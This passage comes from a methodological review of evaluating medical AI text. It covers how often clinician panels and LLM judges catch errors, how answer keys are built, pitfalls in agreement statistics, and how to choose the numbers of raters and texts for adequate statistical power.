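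Some changes of mind were clearly sensible. One expert initially accepted a passage that listed ulcerative colitis as a cause of greasy stools. After reading the judge's comment that the disease affects only the colon, while the body absorbs fat higher in the gut, the expert agreed and rated the error as major.

Experiments on other tasks show how strong such influence can be. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest. When a later suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. Cecil and Freedman's medical experts were less easily swayed: when they had judged a section correct, they kept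 that verdict about two thirds of the time.

Recall would still be low after a harsh correction. The medical adjudicators reached about 24% of their error verdicts only after reading the comments. If we discard all of these verdicts and assume that the annotators had found none of those errors, a single annotator's recall rises from 21% to about 28%.

Cecil and Freedman also note that the adjudicators saw almost only disputed sections, so nobody knows how well they would agree on a random sample. They add that about 900 sections entered the key as correct without adjudication, because neither the annotators nor the judge had flagged them. If some of these contain errors, every recall figure in the table is too high.

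The judge's figures are also too high because its own flags helped decide what the adjudicators saw. The researchers tested this by running GPT-5 nine more times and comparing the new flags with the same keys. Median recall was 67% and 74%, down from 71% and 80%. Nine runs with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash gave 59% and 65%. Even these runs found about three times as many of the errors as a single human annotator did.

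### Overall ratings and a second dataset

Overall ratings were a poor guide to the number of errors in an answer. Cecil and Freedman compared the annotators' average rating of each answer with the share of its sections that contained an error. Answers with more errors tended to get lower ratings, but the correlation was only −0.39. Among short answers with an error in every section, the most common rating was "fully accurate". This is partly because annotators missed many errors and so could not mark answers down for them. A study that asks clinicians only for an overall accuracy score can therefore miss many of the same errors, and its data will not show that they were missed.

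Cecil and Freedman checked whether other answer keys had the same problem. They used MedExpert, a public collection of chatbot answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health in which experts had already marked the errors. The GPT-5 judge flagged 65 sections that were counted as correct in the MedExpert key, and medical adjudicators upheld 51 of these flags (78%).

Some of the upheld errors were small, such as one answer's claim that a woman usually has her feet in stirrups during amniocentesis, in which a doctor draws fluid from the womb through the abdomen. A more dangerous error was calling bleeding after the procedure normal, when it is a reason to contact a doctor.

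The adjudicators also reviewed 59 sections in which MedExpert's experts had recorded an error and the judge had flagged none. They upheld the error in only 32 of these (54%), so the original labels may include false errors as well as miss real ones. But MedExpert's experts were looking for errors that could cause clinical harm, while Cecil and Freedman used a broader definition and warn against treating their check as an audit. The 78% covers only sections that the judge had flagged. It leaves out errors that both the judge and the experts overlooked, so it is not the share of errors that MedExpert missed.

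### Doctors reviewing drafts with planted errors

Planting errors avoids part of this problem because the researchers know where the errors are. In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care physicians handled 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, and four of the drafts contained errors. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians could edit each draft before "sending" it, and the researchers checked whether the edits removed the errors.

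A summary by epocrates, a reference service for doctors, reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors, which puts recall at 25% to 35%. They sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

The physicians were asked to answer patients, not to look for errors, so the result applies better to ordinary use than to a panel whose members know they are checking for mistakes. Four errors are also too few to represent everything a chatbot can get wrong. But the recall is close to Cecil and Freedman's figures for single annotators, although Biro and colleagues did not need adjudicators to decide what counted as an error.

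### Three ways to build an answer key

When researchers don't plant the errors themselves, they usually build an answer key from several raters' labels by majority vote, discussion or adjudication.

A majority vote discards one rater's mistakes, but it also discards real errors that only one rater noticed. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 statements contain an error. Each of three raters independently finds 21% of the errors, as Cecil and Freedman's annotators did, and wrongly flags 1% of the correct statements.

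| Statements that enter the key as errors | Real errors in the key | False alarms in the key |
|---|---|---|
| Those that one rater flags | 21 | 9 |
| Those that all three raters flag | 1 | 0 |
| Those that at least two of three flag | 11 | 0 |
| Those that anyone flags | 51 | 27 |

A majority vote among three raters like these identifies about half as many real errors as one rater would find alone. Majority voting works well when most raters recognise most errors. If each rater found 80% of the errors, the majority vote would identify about 90%.

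In a consensus discussion, a rater who has found an error can explain it to the others, who might otherwise have outvoted them. But a confident or senior colleague can also persuade the group to dismiss a real error, and an error that everyone missed won't be discussed.

Researchers can estimate how many errors all raters missed from how many they found in common. In the study by Hegselmann and colleagues, one student found about 80 of the 114 hallucinations on the final list, and the other found about 101. The second student found 67 of the first student's 80, or 84%. If that student also found 84% of all the hallucinations, there were 101/0.84, or about 120, and both students missed about six. This assumes that the errors one student found were no easier for the other to find than the rest. Some errors are easier for everyone to find, so the true number missed is probably higher.

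Adjudication can start from everything any rater flagged and remove the false alarms, so it makes the best use of raters with low recall. In the example above, a perfect adjudicator would keep the 51 real errors and reject the 27 false alarms, but would never see the other 49 errors, which no rater flagged.

The result also depends heavily on the adjudicator's instructions. Fox and colleagues had AI reviewers try to refute candidate errors in scribes' notes, and the reviewers upheld 618 of 5,898. With the same evidence, the same model verified between 9.3% and 79.0% of candidates, depending on the instruction. People may be less sensitive to wording than these models, but a strict adjudicator and a lenient one can still produce very different answer keys from the same flagged errors.

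Some researchers skip these steps and use a clinician's note as the answer key, although such notes also contain errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports an audit of 98 clinicians' notes against the conversations they describe. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with averages of 10.7 per note in one public collection and 7.1 in the other. In the first collection, just over half of all discrepancies, large and small, were missing facts. A doctor may leave out some facts for good reason, so not all of these omissions are mistakes.

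### Comparing an automatic judge with people

Researchers often test an automatic judge by checking whether it agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another. The comparison is fair only if both agreement figures are based on the same kinds of labels.

Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *ClinHallu* for 7,031 questions about medical images. They split each model's reasoning into its description of the image, its statements of medical knowledge and its reasoning from the two. A judge then compared each part with reference reasoning. Two evaluators with medical backgrounds labelled a 10% sample, and the researchers averaged the judge's agreement with each evaluator. Kappa values are in brackets.

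| Label | Two people | One person and the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer correct | 96.2% (0.919) | 94.0% (0.872) |
| Hallucination in what the model saw | 93.2% (0.861) | 91.7% (0.831) |
| Hallucination in recalled knowledge | 91.5% (0.822) | 89.7% (0.785) |
| Hallucination in combining the two | 91.0% (0.820) | 90.3% (0.805) |

The judge comes within about two percentage points of human agreement on every label, and both columns compare individual readers. This is good evidence that the judge could replace one of these two evaluators, but weaker evidence that the labels are right. A language model wrote the reference reasoning, and the judge, a smaller model from the same family, screened it for format and consistency with the correct answer. A false statement that still led to the right answer could pass that screen, and anyone who then relied on the reference would repeat the mistake.

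*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) tests a system that checks statements about a patient against the medical record by retrieving relevant passages and asking a language model whether they support each statement. For the test, 25 clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 statements from accounts of 100 patients' hospital stays, some written by AI and others by doctors. Three clinicians labelled each statement as supported, not supported or not addressed by the record. The majority label was final, and further physicians settled the 478 statements on which all three had chosen different labels.

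For sentences in AI-written accounts, two clinicians agreed 84.7% of the time, while the best version of the judge matched the answer key 92.7% of the time. The answer key combines the verdicts of several clinicians, so it contains fewer errors than a single clinician's verdicts. The difference between the two figures alone therefore does not establish Chung and colleagues' suggestion that the judge checks facts better than the average clinician.

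Suppose each clinician independently answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time. Two clinicians will agree 82% of the time. The majority of three will be right 97% of the time, so an automatic judge that is also independently right 90% of the time will match that majority in 88% of cases. The judge's agreement rate is six percentage points higher than the clinicians', even though the judge and each clinician are equally accurate.

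For VeriFact, we can work out how often clinicians matched the majority from how often pairs of them agreed. When three clinicians split two to one, only one of the three pairs agrees, but two of the three clinicians are in the majority. If pairs agree with probability p, each clinician therefore matches the majority with a probability of about (1 + p)/2.

| AI-written text divided into | Two clinicians | One clinician and the majority | Best judge and the answer key |
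|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 84.7% | 92% | 92.7% |
| Short claims | 88.5% | 94% | 88.8% |

The middle column overstates how well the clinicians did, because each clinician's vote counted towards the majority. The judge's figures are also inflated, since they come from the best of many settings that the researchers tested against the same answer key. On these numbers, the judge performed about as well as a clinician on sentences and perhaps somewhat worse on short claims.

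The clinicians agreed much less about errors than the overall figures suggest. For short claims in AI-written text, agreement fell from 88.5% to 34.0%, and AC1 from 0.88 to 0.09, when Chung and colleagues counted only claims that at least one clinician had called "not supported". Some fall is inevitable, because this selection leaves out every claim that all three clinicians considered supported. But the published figures for the whole dataset imply that when one clinician chose "not supported", all three did so less than a tenth of the time. The clinicians' labels are therefore least certain for the claims that a safety check has to find.

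Automatic judges and clinicians may also notice different kinds of error. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) compared physicians with two automatic judges on 100 AI-drafted messages. The physicians found errors in 57 messages, and the judges found them in 43 and 36. The physicians reported more clinical reasoning errors (54, compared with 43 and 36) but fewer communication and readability problems (16, compared with 37 and 32).

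### Generous and empty forms of agreement

*MedCaseAgent* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that writes case reports about patients with rare diseases. To check their automatic judges, the researchers had five clinicians review six reports each, which gave 30 assessments of ten cases. They compared each clinician's scores with the judges' scores for the same report.

Chu and colleagues counted two scores on a ten-point scale as agreeing if they were no more than two points apart. By this rule, the judges agreed with the clinicians on factuality in 23 of 30 assessments, on clinical coherence and citation accuracy in 24, and on omissions in 26.

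Under this rule, two people who each picked a score from 1 to 10 at random would agree 44% of the time. If they picked at random from only 6, 7, 8 and 9, a plausible range for reports of decent quality, they would agree 87.5% of the time, or in about 26 of 30 assessments. The counts alone therefore can't show that the judges distinguished good reports from bad ones.

Chu and colleagues also reported weighted kappas of 0.69 to 0.76, which are much better evidence than agreement counts because they correct for chance. Omissions had the most agreements but the lowest kappa. With only ten cases, all these figures are uncertain.

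For hallucinations, the clinicians and judges gave a pass or fail, and both passed the report in all 30 assessments. The paper reports this as exact agreement of 1.00 and correctly leaves kappa and the ICC undefined. A judge that passed every report without reading it would have achieved the same result. The 30 passes provide no evidence about recall, because there was no recorded hallucination for the judges to find. They suggest that the judges don't often raise false alarms, but only if the reports were free of hallucinations. Otherwise, the clinicians and judges missed the same errors. Chu and colleagues could have added reports with known hallucinations to test whether the clinicians and judges caught them.

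### When a judge matches a panel that misses errors

If an automatic judge matches a panel, researchers can use it to predict what that panel would say. This is enough for preferences, where researchers want to know the panel's opinion. When the task is to find errors, however, a judge that agrees perfectly with the panel will miss every error the panel misses.

Suppose a set of texts contains 100 errors and the panel finds 21. Judge A flags the same 21. Judge B flags those 21 plus 50 that the panel missed, with no false alarms. Measured against the panel, Judge A has perfect recall and precision. Judge B also has perfect recall, but its precision is only 21/71, or 30%, so researchers would probably choose Judge A, even though it misses 79 errors and Judge B misses 29. Cecil and Freedman's judge, whose precision against the unanimous annotators was 2%, was in much the same position as Judge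 B.

Good results on one kind of error may also not carry over to another. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested eight judge designs on pairs of notes that differed by a single error. The judges gave the faulty note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission, where chance would give 50%. According to the same paper, the physicians in a planted-error study by Biro and colleagues caught omissions about as often as factual errors. A judge that matches doctors on hallucinations could therefore still be much worse than they are at catching omissions.

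In the paper, detection improved when a model first listed the facts in the conversation and then checked whether each one appeared in the note. The best version caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones.

Researchers can test whether an automatic judge is correct, and not just whether it agrees with the panel, by having adjudicators review the passages that only the judge or only the panel flagged, without knowing which of them did. Adding a random sample of passages that neither flagged would give some idea of how many errors both missed. Planting a few errors in that sample would show how many the adjudicators miss.

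## How many raters and how many texts

Researchers planning a panel study have to choose two sample sizes, the number of raters and the number of texts. The raters are a sample of the people who might read such texts, and the texts are a sample of what the system might write, so a large sample of one cannot make up for a small sample of the other.

### Two samples in one study

Piya and Beheshti showed the same three pairs of summaries to all 23 raters. The raters' choices are good evidence of how similar people would judge those pairs, but not of how AgenticSum would do on other notes.

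The sample size for generalising to other notes is the number of notes, which here is three. The raters favoured AgenticSum on all of them. If each system were equally likely to win on any note, AgenticSum would win all three with a probability of 1/8, and the two-sided p-value would be 0.25. A thousand raters would make us surer of the winner on each note but wouldn't increase the number of notes.

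This test does not use the size of AgenticSum's lead in severity, which was similar on every note (1.83, 1.82 and 2.17 points). A paired t-test, which compares the average lead with how much it varies between notes, gives a two-sided p-value of 0.0035 and a 95% interval from 1.45 to 2.43 points. But the t-test assumes that the leads follow a bell curve, which we cannot confirm with three notes, and that the notes are a random sample of the notes we care about. The second assumption is doubtful because every draft in the survey contained hallucinations. The lead was only 0.23, far below the interval, on the much larger collection of notes scored by an automatic judge, although the judge may have been less sensitive than people.

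Using many texts but only one rater is just as risky. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, generated 29,256 chatbot answers to simulated mental health patients and had several language models judge them, including on whether they advised the patient to seek medical care. On the same set of answers, Olmo detected this advice more often when the patient's message lacked detail, while Qwen detected it more often when the message was detailed. Both differences were statistically significant, so a study using only one of these judges would have reported a clear result that the other contradicted.

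*Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* addresses the same problem in psychology experiments. It recommends that anyone repeating such a study choose new stimuli as well as new participants, and says they will often need more stimuli than the original study had. For AgenticSum, that would mean using new notes, not just having another 23 people read the same three.

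### How each sample affects the result

Suppose every rater scores both systems' summaries of every text, and the researchers subtract one score from the other. The variance of the average difference measures how much that average would change if they repeated the study with new raters and new texts. It has three terms:

Variance = V_rater / R + V_text / T + V_residual / (R × T)

R is the number of raters and T is the number of texts. V_rater is the variance between raters in how large a gap they generally see between the systems. Harshness that a rater applies equally to both systems does not affect it. V_text is the variance between texts in the true size of that gap, since one system may lead by more on some notes than on others. V_residual covers everything else, including rating mistakes and a rater's particular reaction to one text.

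The following table uses invented values of 0.3 for V_rater, 0.6 for V_text and 1.2 for V_residual. The standard error is the square root of the total variance, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the average.

| Raters | Texts | Rater term | Text term | Residual term | Total | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 3 | 0.013 | 0.200 | 0.017 | 0.230 | 0.48 |
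| 230 | 3 | 0.001 | 0.200 | 0.002 | 0.203 | 0.45 |
| 23 | 30 | 0.013 | 0.020 | 0.002 | 0.035 | 0.19 |
| 6 | 12 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.017 | 0.117 | 0.34 |

Recruiting ten times as many raters hardly changes the standard error, because the text term stays at 0.200. Even with infinitely many raters, the standard error would still be 0.45. Using ten times as many texts also requires 690 ratings, but it cuts the standard error to 0.19.

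The last row has about as many ratings as the first (72 and 69) but half the variance. When every rater reads every text and the number of ratings is fixed, the variance is smallest if the rater term and the text term are equal, as they are in the last row.

If the researchers are making a claim only about the three notes in the first row, they can leave out the text term, which gives a variance of 0.030 and a standard error of 0.17. The same data can therefore give a precise estimate for those three notes but a very imprecise one for notes in general.

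Researchers in educational testing call this approach generalizability theory. They first split the variance in scores among raters, tasks and occasions, and then project how reliable other designs would be (*LLM Judges as Raters*, 2026). The table above is a small example of such a projection. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applies the method to essay scores from two human and seven AI raters. It treats both the raters and the writing tasks as samples from larger groups because it aims to generalise beyond those in the study.

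### Where physicians' disagreement comes from

Physicians' ratings in HealthBench, a large test of medical chatbots that OpenAI released in 2025, can be used to estimate variances like these. Physicians read a conversation and a chatbot's answer and decided whether the answer met a written criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Each case is one answer paired with one of 34 criteria. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

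| Source of variance in the labels | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Which physician judged | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Which criterion applied | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Everything else (the residual) | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The 2.4% means that physicians differed little in how generous they were overall. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven physicians with unusual pass rates, the share of disputed cases fell by only 0.06 percentage points. The 15.8% arises because answers met some criteria more often than others.

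The residual is harder to interpret because Borgohain and Mariathas's model has no separate term for the case. They attribute the residual to physicians' individual reactions to particular cases and to each physician's own inconsistency, but it also includes differences between answers on which the physicians agreed. For example, if two physicians both pass a good answer and both fail a bad one, the labels vary even though the physicians agree.

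We can estimate the size of this part from the share of disputed cases. Two matching yes-or-no labels have a variance of 0, and two opposite labels have a variance of 0.5. About 22% of pairs disagreed, so the average variance within a case is about 0.11. After we subtract the physicians' differences in generosity, disagreement accounts for roughly 0.106 of the residual's 0.148. Roughly the remaining quarter comes from differences between answers on which the physicians agreed.

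No physician judged a case twice, so it is unknown how much of the disagreement comes from physicians being inconsistent with themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists who re-read borderline samples gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time. Such inconsistency could be a large part of the residual, but reading biopsies is a different task.

#### Missing context and borderline answers

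A separate group of physicians had labelled some of the conversations by the type of uncertainty they contained. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where information was missing or the wording was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high. They disagreed on 13.4% of cases where the conversation was clear but the medical evidence was uncertain, almost the same as with no uncertainty. Another set of labels recorded whether the conversation gave enough context. Physicians disagreed on 35.3% of cases without enough context and 25.8% of cases with enough.

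A panel will probably agree more if its raters have the full source note instead of an extract. The gain may be modest, since the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Medical specialty also explained little of it, as no two specialties differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons.

Physicians disagreed most about answers of middling quality and least about answers that nearly everyone passed or failed. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality by the share of physicians who passed an answer, and two physicians who disagree automatically produce a pass rate of 50%. When the researchers left the label in question out of the quality measure, the relationship weakened but did not disappear. A study that includes only very good and very bad summaries will therefore tend to find more agreement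 than physicians would reach on a system's everyday output.

#### Why one physician is not enough

Physicians can pass the same share of answers overall and still disagree about individual ones, so the 2.4% doesn't mean that a study needs only one physician. Suppose two physicians each pass a random 77% of answers. The physician's share of the variance is zero, yet they disagree on 35% of the answers. In HealthBench, the pass rate of 77% and the share of disputed cases imply a kappa of roughly 0.37, so one physician's verdict only weakly predicts another's.

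Differences in generosity also matter more in a study with one rater than the 2.4% suggests. A variance of 0.0043 is a standard deviation of 6.6 percentage points. If one physician judges every answer, the measured pass rate could be 13 points too high or too low, and judging more answers will not reduce this error. The error largely cancels when the same physician judges two systems, unless that physician prefers one system's style, which HealthBench's 2.4% doesn't measure.

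### Dividing a fixed budget

Researchers who can collect only a fixed number of ratings must choose between many ratings of a few texts and a few ratings of many. Recent studies seem to recommend opposite choices.

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, simulated ratings based on data about toxic comments and offensive tweets. One simulated model gave the same pattern of ratings as people, and the other was slightly off. The researchers measured how easily a statistical test could tell the two models apart. When they scored each model by how far its average rating for a text was from the human average, more ratings per text often helped most, up to 100. With 1,000 texts, the test needed at least 25 ratings of each. When they instead counted the texts on which each model was closer to the human ratings, adding texts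 helped more.

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) recommends collecting one rating per text. Professional translators marked errors in machine translations, producing nearly 140,000 ratings of short passages. Riley and colleagues repeatedly drew smaller studies from these data and checked how often a second study confirmed the direction of every significant difference in the first. Rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice.

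The two results differ partly because the researchers measured different things. For a plain average, extra ratings of the same text reduce only the noise from raters, while new texts also reduce the noise from the choice of texts. If the six raters in the last row of the variance table each read a separate set of 12 texts, instead of all reading the same 12, their 72 ratings would cover 72 texts and the standard error would fall from 0.34 to 0.27.

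Random errors do not cancel in the distance between two averages, however, because a distance cannot be negative. Suppose that on every text, half the raters give a severity of 2 and half give a 4, and that a perfect model reproduces this split. With one rating per text from the raters and one from the model, the distance is 0 on half the texts and 2 on the other half, so it averages 1 however many texts there are. With 100 ratings per text from each, both averages are close to 3 and the typical distance is about 0.1.

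*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) found a similar split with categories instead of scores. One or two ratings per text were usually best when a model only had to match the majority label, but 40 to 240 were best when it had to match the full spread of opinion. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) summarises this as a choice between breadth and depth, and argues that the usual one to five raters are often too few.

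| Study | What the researchers measured | Better use of a fixed budget | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homan and colleagues | Distance from people's average score | More ratings per text | Social media posts |
| Homan and colleagues | Number of texts on which a model comes closer | More texts | Social media posts |
| Pandita and colleagues, 2025 | Match with the majority label | Usually more texts | Social media posts and chatbot conversations |
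| Pandita and colleagues, 2025 | Match with the spread of labels | More ratings per text | Social media posts and chatbot conversations |
| Riley and colleagues | Ranking by average error score | More texts | Machine translations |

None of this material is medical. Raters may legitimately disagree about whether a comment is offensive, so the spread of opinion is worth measuring, but there is a right answer to whether a medical summary changed a weekly dose to a daily one.

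#### When the same raters read many texts

The simulations by Homan and colleagues treated every rating as independent, but in most real studies each person rates many texts. Suppose ten raters each compare ten pairs of summaries, and seven always prefer System X's style while three always prefer System Y's. X gets 70 of 100 choices. If we treat these as 100 independent choices, the two-sided p-value is 0.00008. But the choices came from only ten independent raters, and a 7 to 3 split among them gives a p-value of 0.34.

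In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of ignoring who gave which rating. They used 350 chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by the same 123 people. In one set of simulations, they drew a group of raters and kept the same people for every conversation. In the other, they drew raters separately for each conversation. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.045 when the raters stayed the same and 0.019 when they were drawn separately.

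The error was more serious when the difference between the models was smaller. Ignoring the raters' identities gave a significant result with 25,000 ratings, but the result was not significant even with 50,000 when the analysis took identities into account. For toxic comments, which groups of people had rated in batches of 20, accounting for the batches raised the number of ratings needed for significance from 500 to 2,500. Pandita, Welty and colleagues recommend that researchers consider having more people rate each item. These data are not medical either, but the problem arises in any study where people rate more than one text.

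#### What this means for medical texts

Medical notes vary widely, which is a strong reason to include more texts. A system may summarise heart failure well but make serious errors with psychiatric histories. The 200 patients in Croxford and colleagues' study came from 11 specialties, an average of about 18 per specialty. If ten raters could give only 200 ratings in total and all read the same 20 notes, the study would average fewer than two notes per specialty.

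The best argument for several raters per text is that one person misses many errors, as Cecil and Freedman's annotators did. This matters a great deal for estimating how many dangerous errors a system makes, but it may not matter much for comparing two systems' average scores, as long as raters miss similar errors in both.

Researchers can combine the approaches by having one person read most texts and several people read a random subset. They can then estimate agreement from the subset without having every text rated twice.

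### Power and the smallest significant result

A study's power is the probability that it will produce a statistically significant result if there is a real effect of a given size. Many researchers aim for at least 80%.

When raters choose between two texts, a panel needs at least six raters to reach p < 0.05 in a two-sided test. If all five raters in a panel of five pick the same text, the p-value is 0.031 in a one-sided test but 0.0625 in a two-sided test. A panel of six reaches two-sided significance only if all six agree. The table shows how many votes larger panels need, and how often they will get them if 65% or 80% of all possible raters would pick the favoured text.

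| Raters | Votes needed, two-sided | Power if the true share is 65% | Power if the true share is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Impossible | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | 6 | 8% | 26% |
| 10 | 9 | 9% | 38% |
| 23 | 17 | 25% | 84% |
| 50 | 33 | 51% | 99% |
| 100 | 61 | 83% | Over 99% |

A panel of 23 is large enough to detect a strong preference but will miss a moderate one three times out of four. A 14 to 9 split therefore does not show that the texts are equally good.

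The same table applies to texts if we count how many notes each system wins. A study with five notes can't reach two-sided significance by this test, no matter how many raters it has. With 23 notes, one system has to win at least 17 for significance.

#### Why significant results from small studies exaggerate

Suppose 65% of all possible raters would pick the draft as more hallucinated. A panel of 23 gets a significant result in that direction only if at least 17 raters, or 74%, pick the draft, so every such result overstates the true share. These results average 77.5%, which is 27.5 percentage points above an even split instead of 15. With 100 raters, the significant results average about 66.5%.

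If journals publish mainly significant results, readers will mostly see exaggerated effects. A small study can also occasionally find a significant effect in the wrong direction.

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) examined 117 comparisons of a new system with its best rival, taken from 41 papers at a 2019 language research conference. Of these experiments, 69% used 100 texts or fewer, and 57% collected three ratings per text. The researchers then simulated ratings, using several large datasets to estimate how much raters and texts vary. Under typical conditions, three raters and 100 texts gave less than an 80% chance (statistical power) of detecting a difference between systems smaller than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5.

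Card and colleagues found that even when raters varied little, a study of 100 texts needed ten or more ratings per text to detect a difference of 0.05. Readers often could not check a study's power, because 34% of the experiments did not report the number of ratings per text and 28% did not report the total number of raters.

Researchers can estimate power before a study by choosing a plausible effect, simulating the study thousands of times and counting how often the result is significant. The effect should come from earlier studies, a pilot or a judgment about what difference would matter. It should not come from the study's own result, because a panel that found a large effect by chance would then seem to have had high power. Chance may also have inflated the 78.3% from one panel of 23, so that figure is a poor basis for planning the next study. The lower end of its confidence interval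 is 56.3%, and if that were the true rate, even a study with 100 raters would usually miss the effect.

### Rare severe errors

A dangerous system may make a severe error in only one summary in 50. A small study will often include no such summary and find nothing wrong.

If a share p of a system's texts contain a severe error, the probability that n randomly chosen texts contain no severe errors is (1 − p)^n. When a sample has no severe errors, the upper limit for p at 95% confidence is the value that makes this probability 5%. That limit is 9.5% for 30 texts, because 0.905^30 ≈ 0.05, and 63% for three texts. For larger samples, it is approximately 3 divided by the number of texts.

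These limits assume that the panel notices every severe error. If it notices only half, the true rate could be twice as high.

| Texts with no severe error found | Upper limit if the panel notices every error | Upper limit if it notices half |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 52% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 19% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 5.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Extra raters can improve the chance of noticing an error, but they cannot find errors in texts that nobody sampled. If 1,000 perfect raters read the same three notes and find nothing severe, the upper limit on the rate of severe errors is still 63%. Researchers therefore have to calculate the limit from the number of texts, not the number of ratings. In Chu and colleagues' study, clinicians found no hallucination in 30 assessments of ten cases. Even if they missed nothing, the upper limit on the hallucination rate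 is 26%, not the 9.5% that 30 separate cases would give.

Comparing two systems takes even more texts. Suppose severe errors occur in 2% of one system's notes and 1% of another's. To have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference, researchers would need about 2,300 notes from each system. Few panels can read that many. Researchers could instead choose difficult notes, where errors are more common, but the error rate would no longer describe ordinary use.

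### Designs and analyses that count both samples

In a crossed design, every rater judges every text, as Deschepper and colleagues' 31 clinicians did. This lets analysts distinguish harsh raters from bad texts.

When researchers compare systems, having the same rater judge both systems' versions of a text matters even more. Riley and colleagues found that this made rankings much more stable than assigning translations without this rule, and roughly doubled their stability for English-to-German translations. The rule requires no extra ratings, because it only changes which rater reads which text.

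#### Mixed models

A mixed model is a statistical model that estimates the difference between systems while allowing for variation among raters and texts. A typical one for severity ratings is

score = baseline + system + rater + text + (rater × system) + (text × system) + residual

The rater term allows for harsh and lenient raters, and the text term for notes that are difficult for any system. The two terms with a multiplication sign matter most in a comparison, because they allow for raters who prefer one system's style and notes that suit one system better. A model that omits them can treat 69 ratings of three notes almost like 69 separate tests of the system. Card and colleagues included all this variation in their simulations and recommend mixed models for analysing human ratings.

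A mixed model cannot make up for too little data. With only three notes, its estimate of the variation between notes may be far too low or too high. The model also assumes that the raters and texts resemble random samples. If the researchers chose only notes with obviously bad drafts, its results will be misleading for ordinary notes.

#### Resampling raters and texts

Bootstrapping estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data. For a crossed study, it works as follows:

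1. Draw as many texts as the study had, at random, putting each one back so that it can come up again.
2. Draw the same number of raters as the study had in the same way, and keep each rater's scores for all the chosen texts.
3. Calculate the average difference between the systems.
4. Repeat this thousands of times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the results is an approximate confidence interval.

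Keeping each rater's scores together preserves the relationship among them. If different groups of raters read different batches of texts, researchers should draw whole batches first, as Pandita, Welty and colleagues did with the toxic comments.

Resampling also works badly with very few texts. In the AgenticSum study, the average lead on each of the three notes was between 1.82 and 2.17 points. If we redraw only the notes, the overall average can never fall outside that range, although the lead on a new note might well. The resulting interval would be narrower than the t-test's range of 1.45 to 2.43, which was already too narrow.

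#### Radiology's multi-reader multi-case method

Radiologists faced the same problem long before AI-written notes. When they test a new imaging method, they need to know whether it will help other radiologists with other patients. In a multi-reader multi-case study, several radiologists interpret the same scans under two conditions, such as with and without computer assistance. They usually wait several weeks between readings so they don't remember the scans. The researchers compare the readings with an answer key, such as biopsy results, and treat both the readers and the cases as random samples in their analysis.

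Several clinicians could look for errors in two systems' summaries of the same clinical notes. Checking their findings would require an answer key, made by planting errors or by careful adjudication.

A fully crossed study can be too much work, so researchers may divide the readers and cases into groups. Suppose 12 clinicians can each compare 30 pairs of summaries. If they all read the same 30 pairs, the variances in the earlier example give a standard error of 0.22. If four groups of three clinicians each read a different set of 30, the study covers 120 source notes and the standard error falls to 0.18, with the same workload per clinician. Three people still read each pair, so the researchers can measure agreement.
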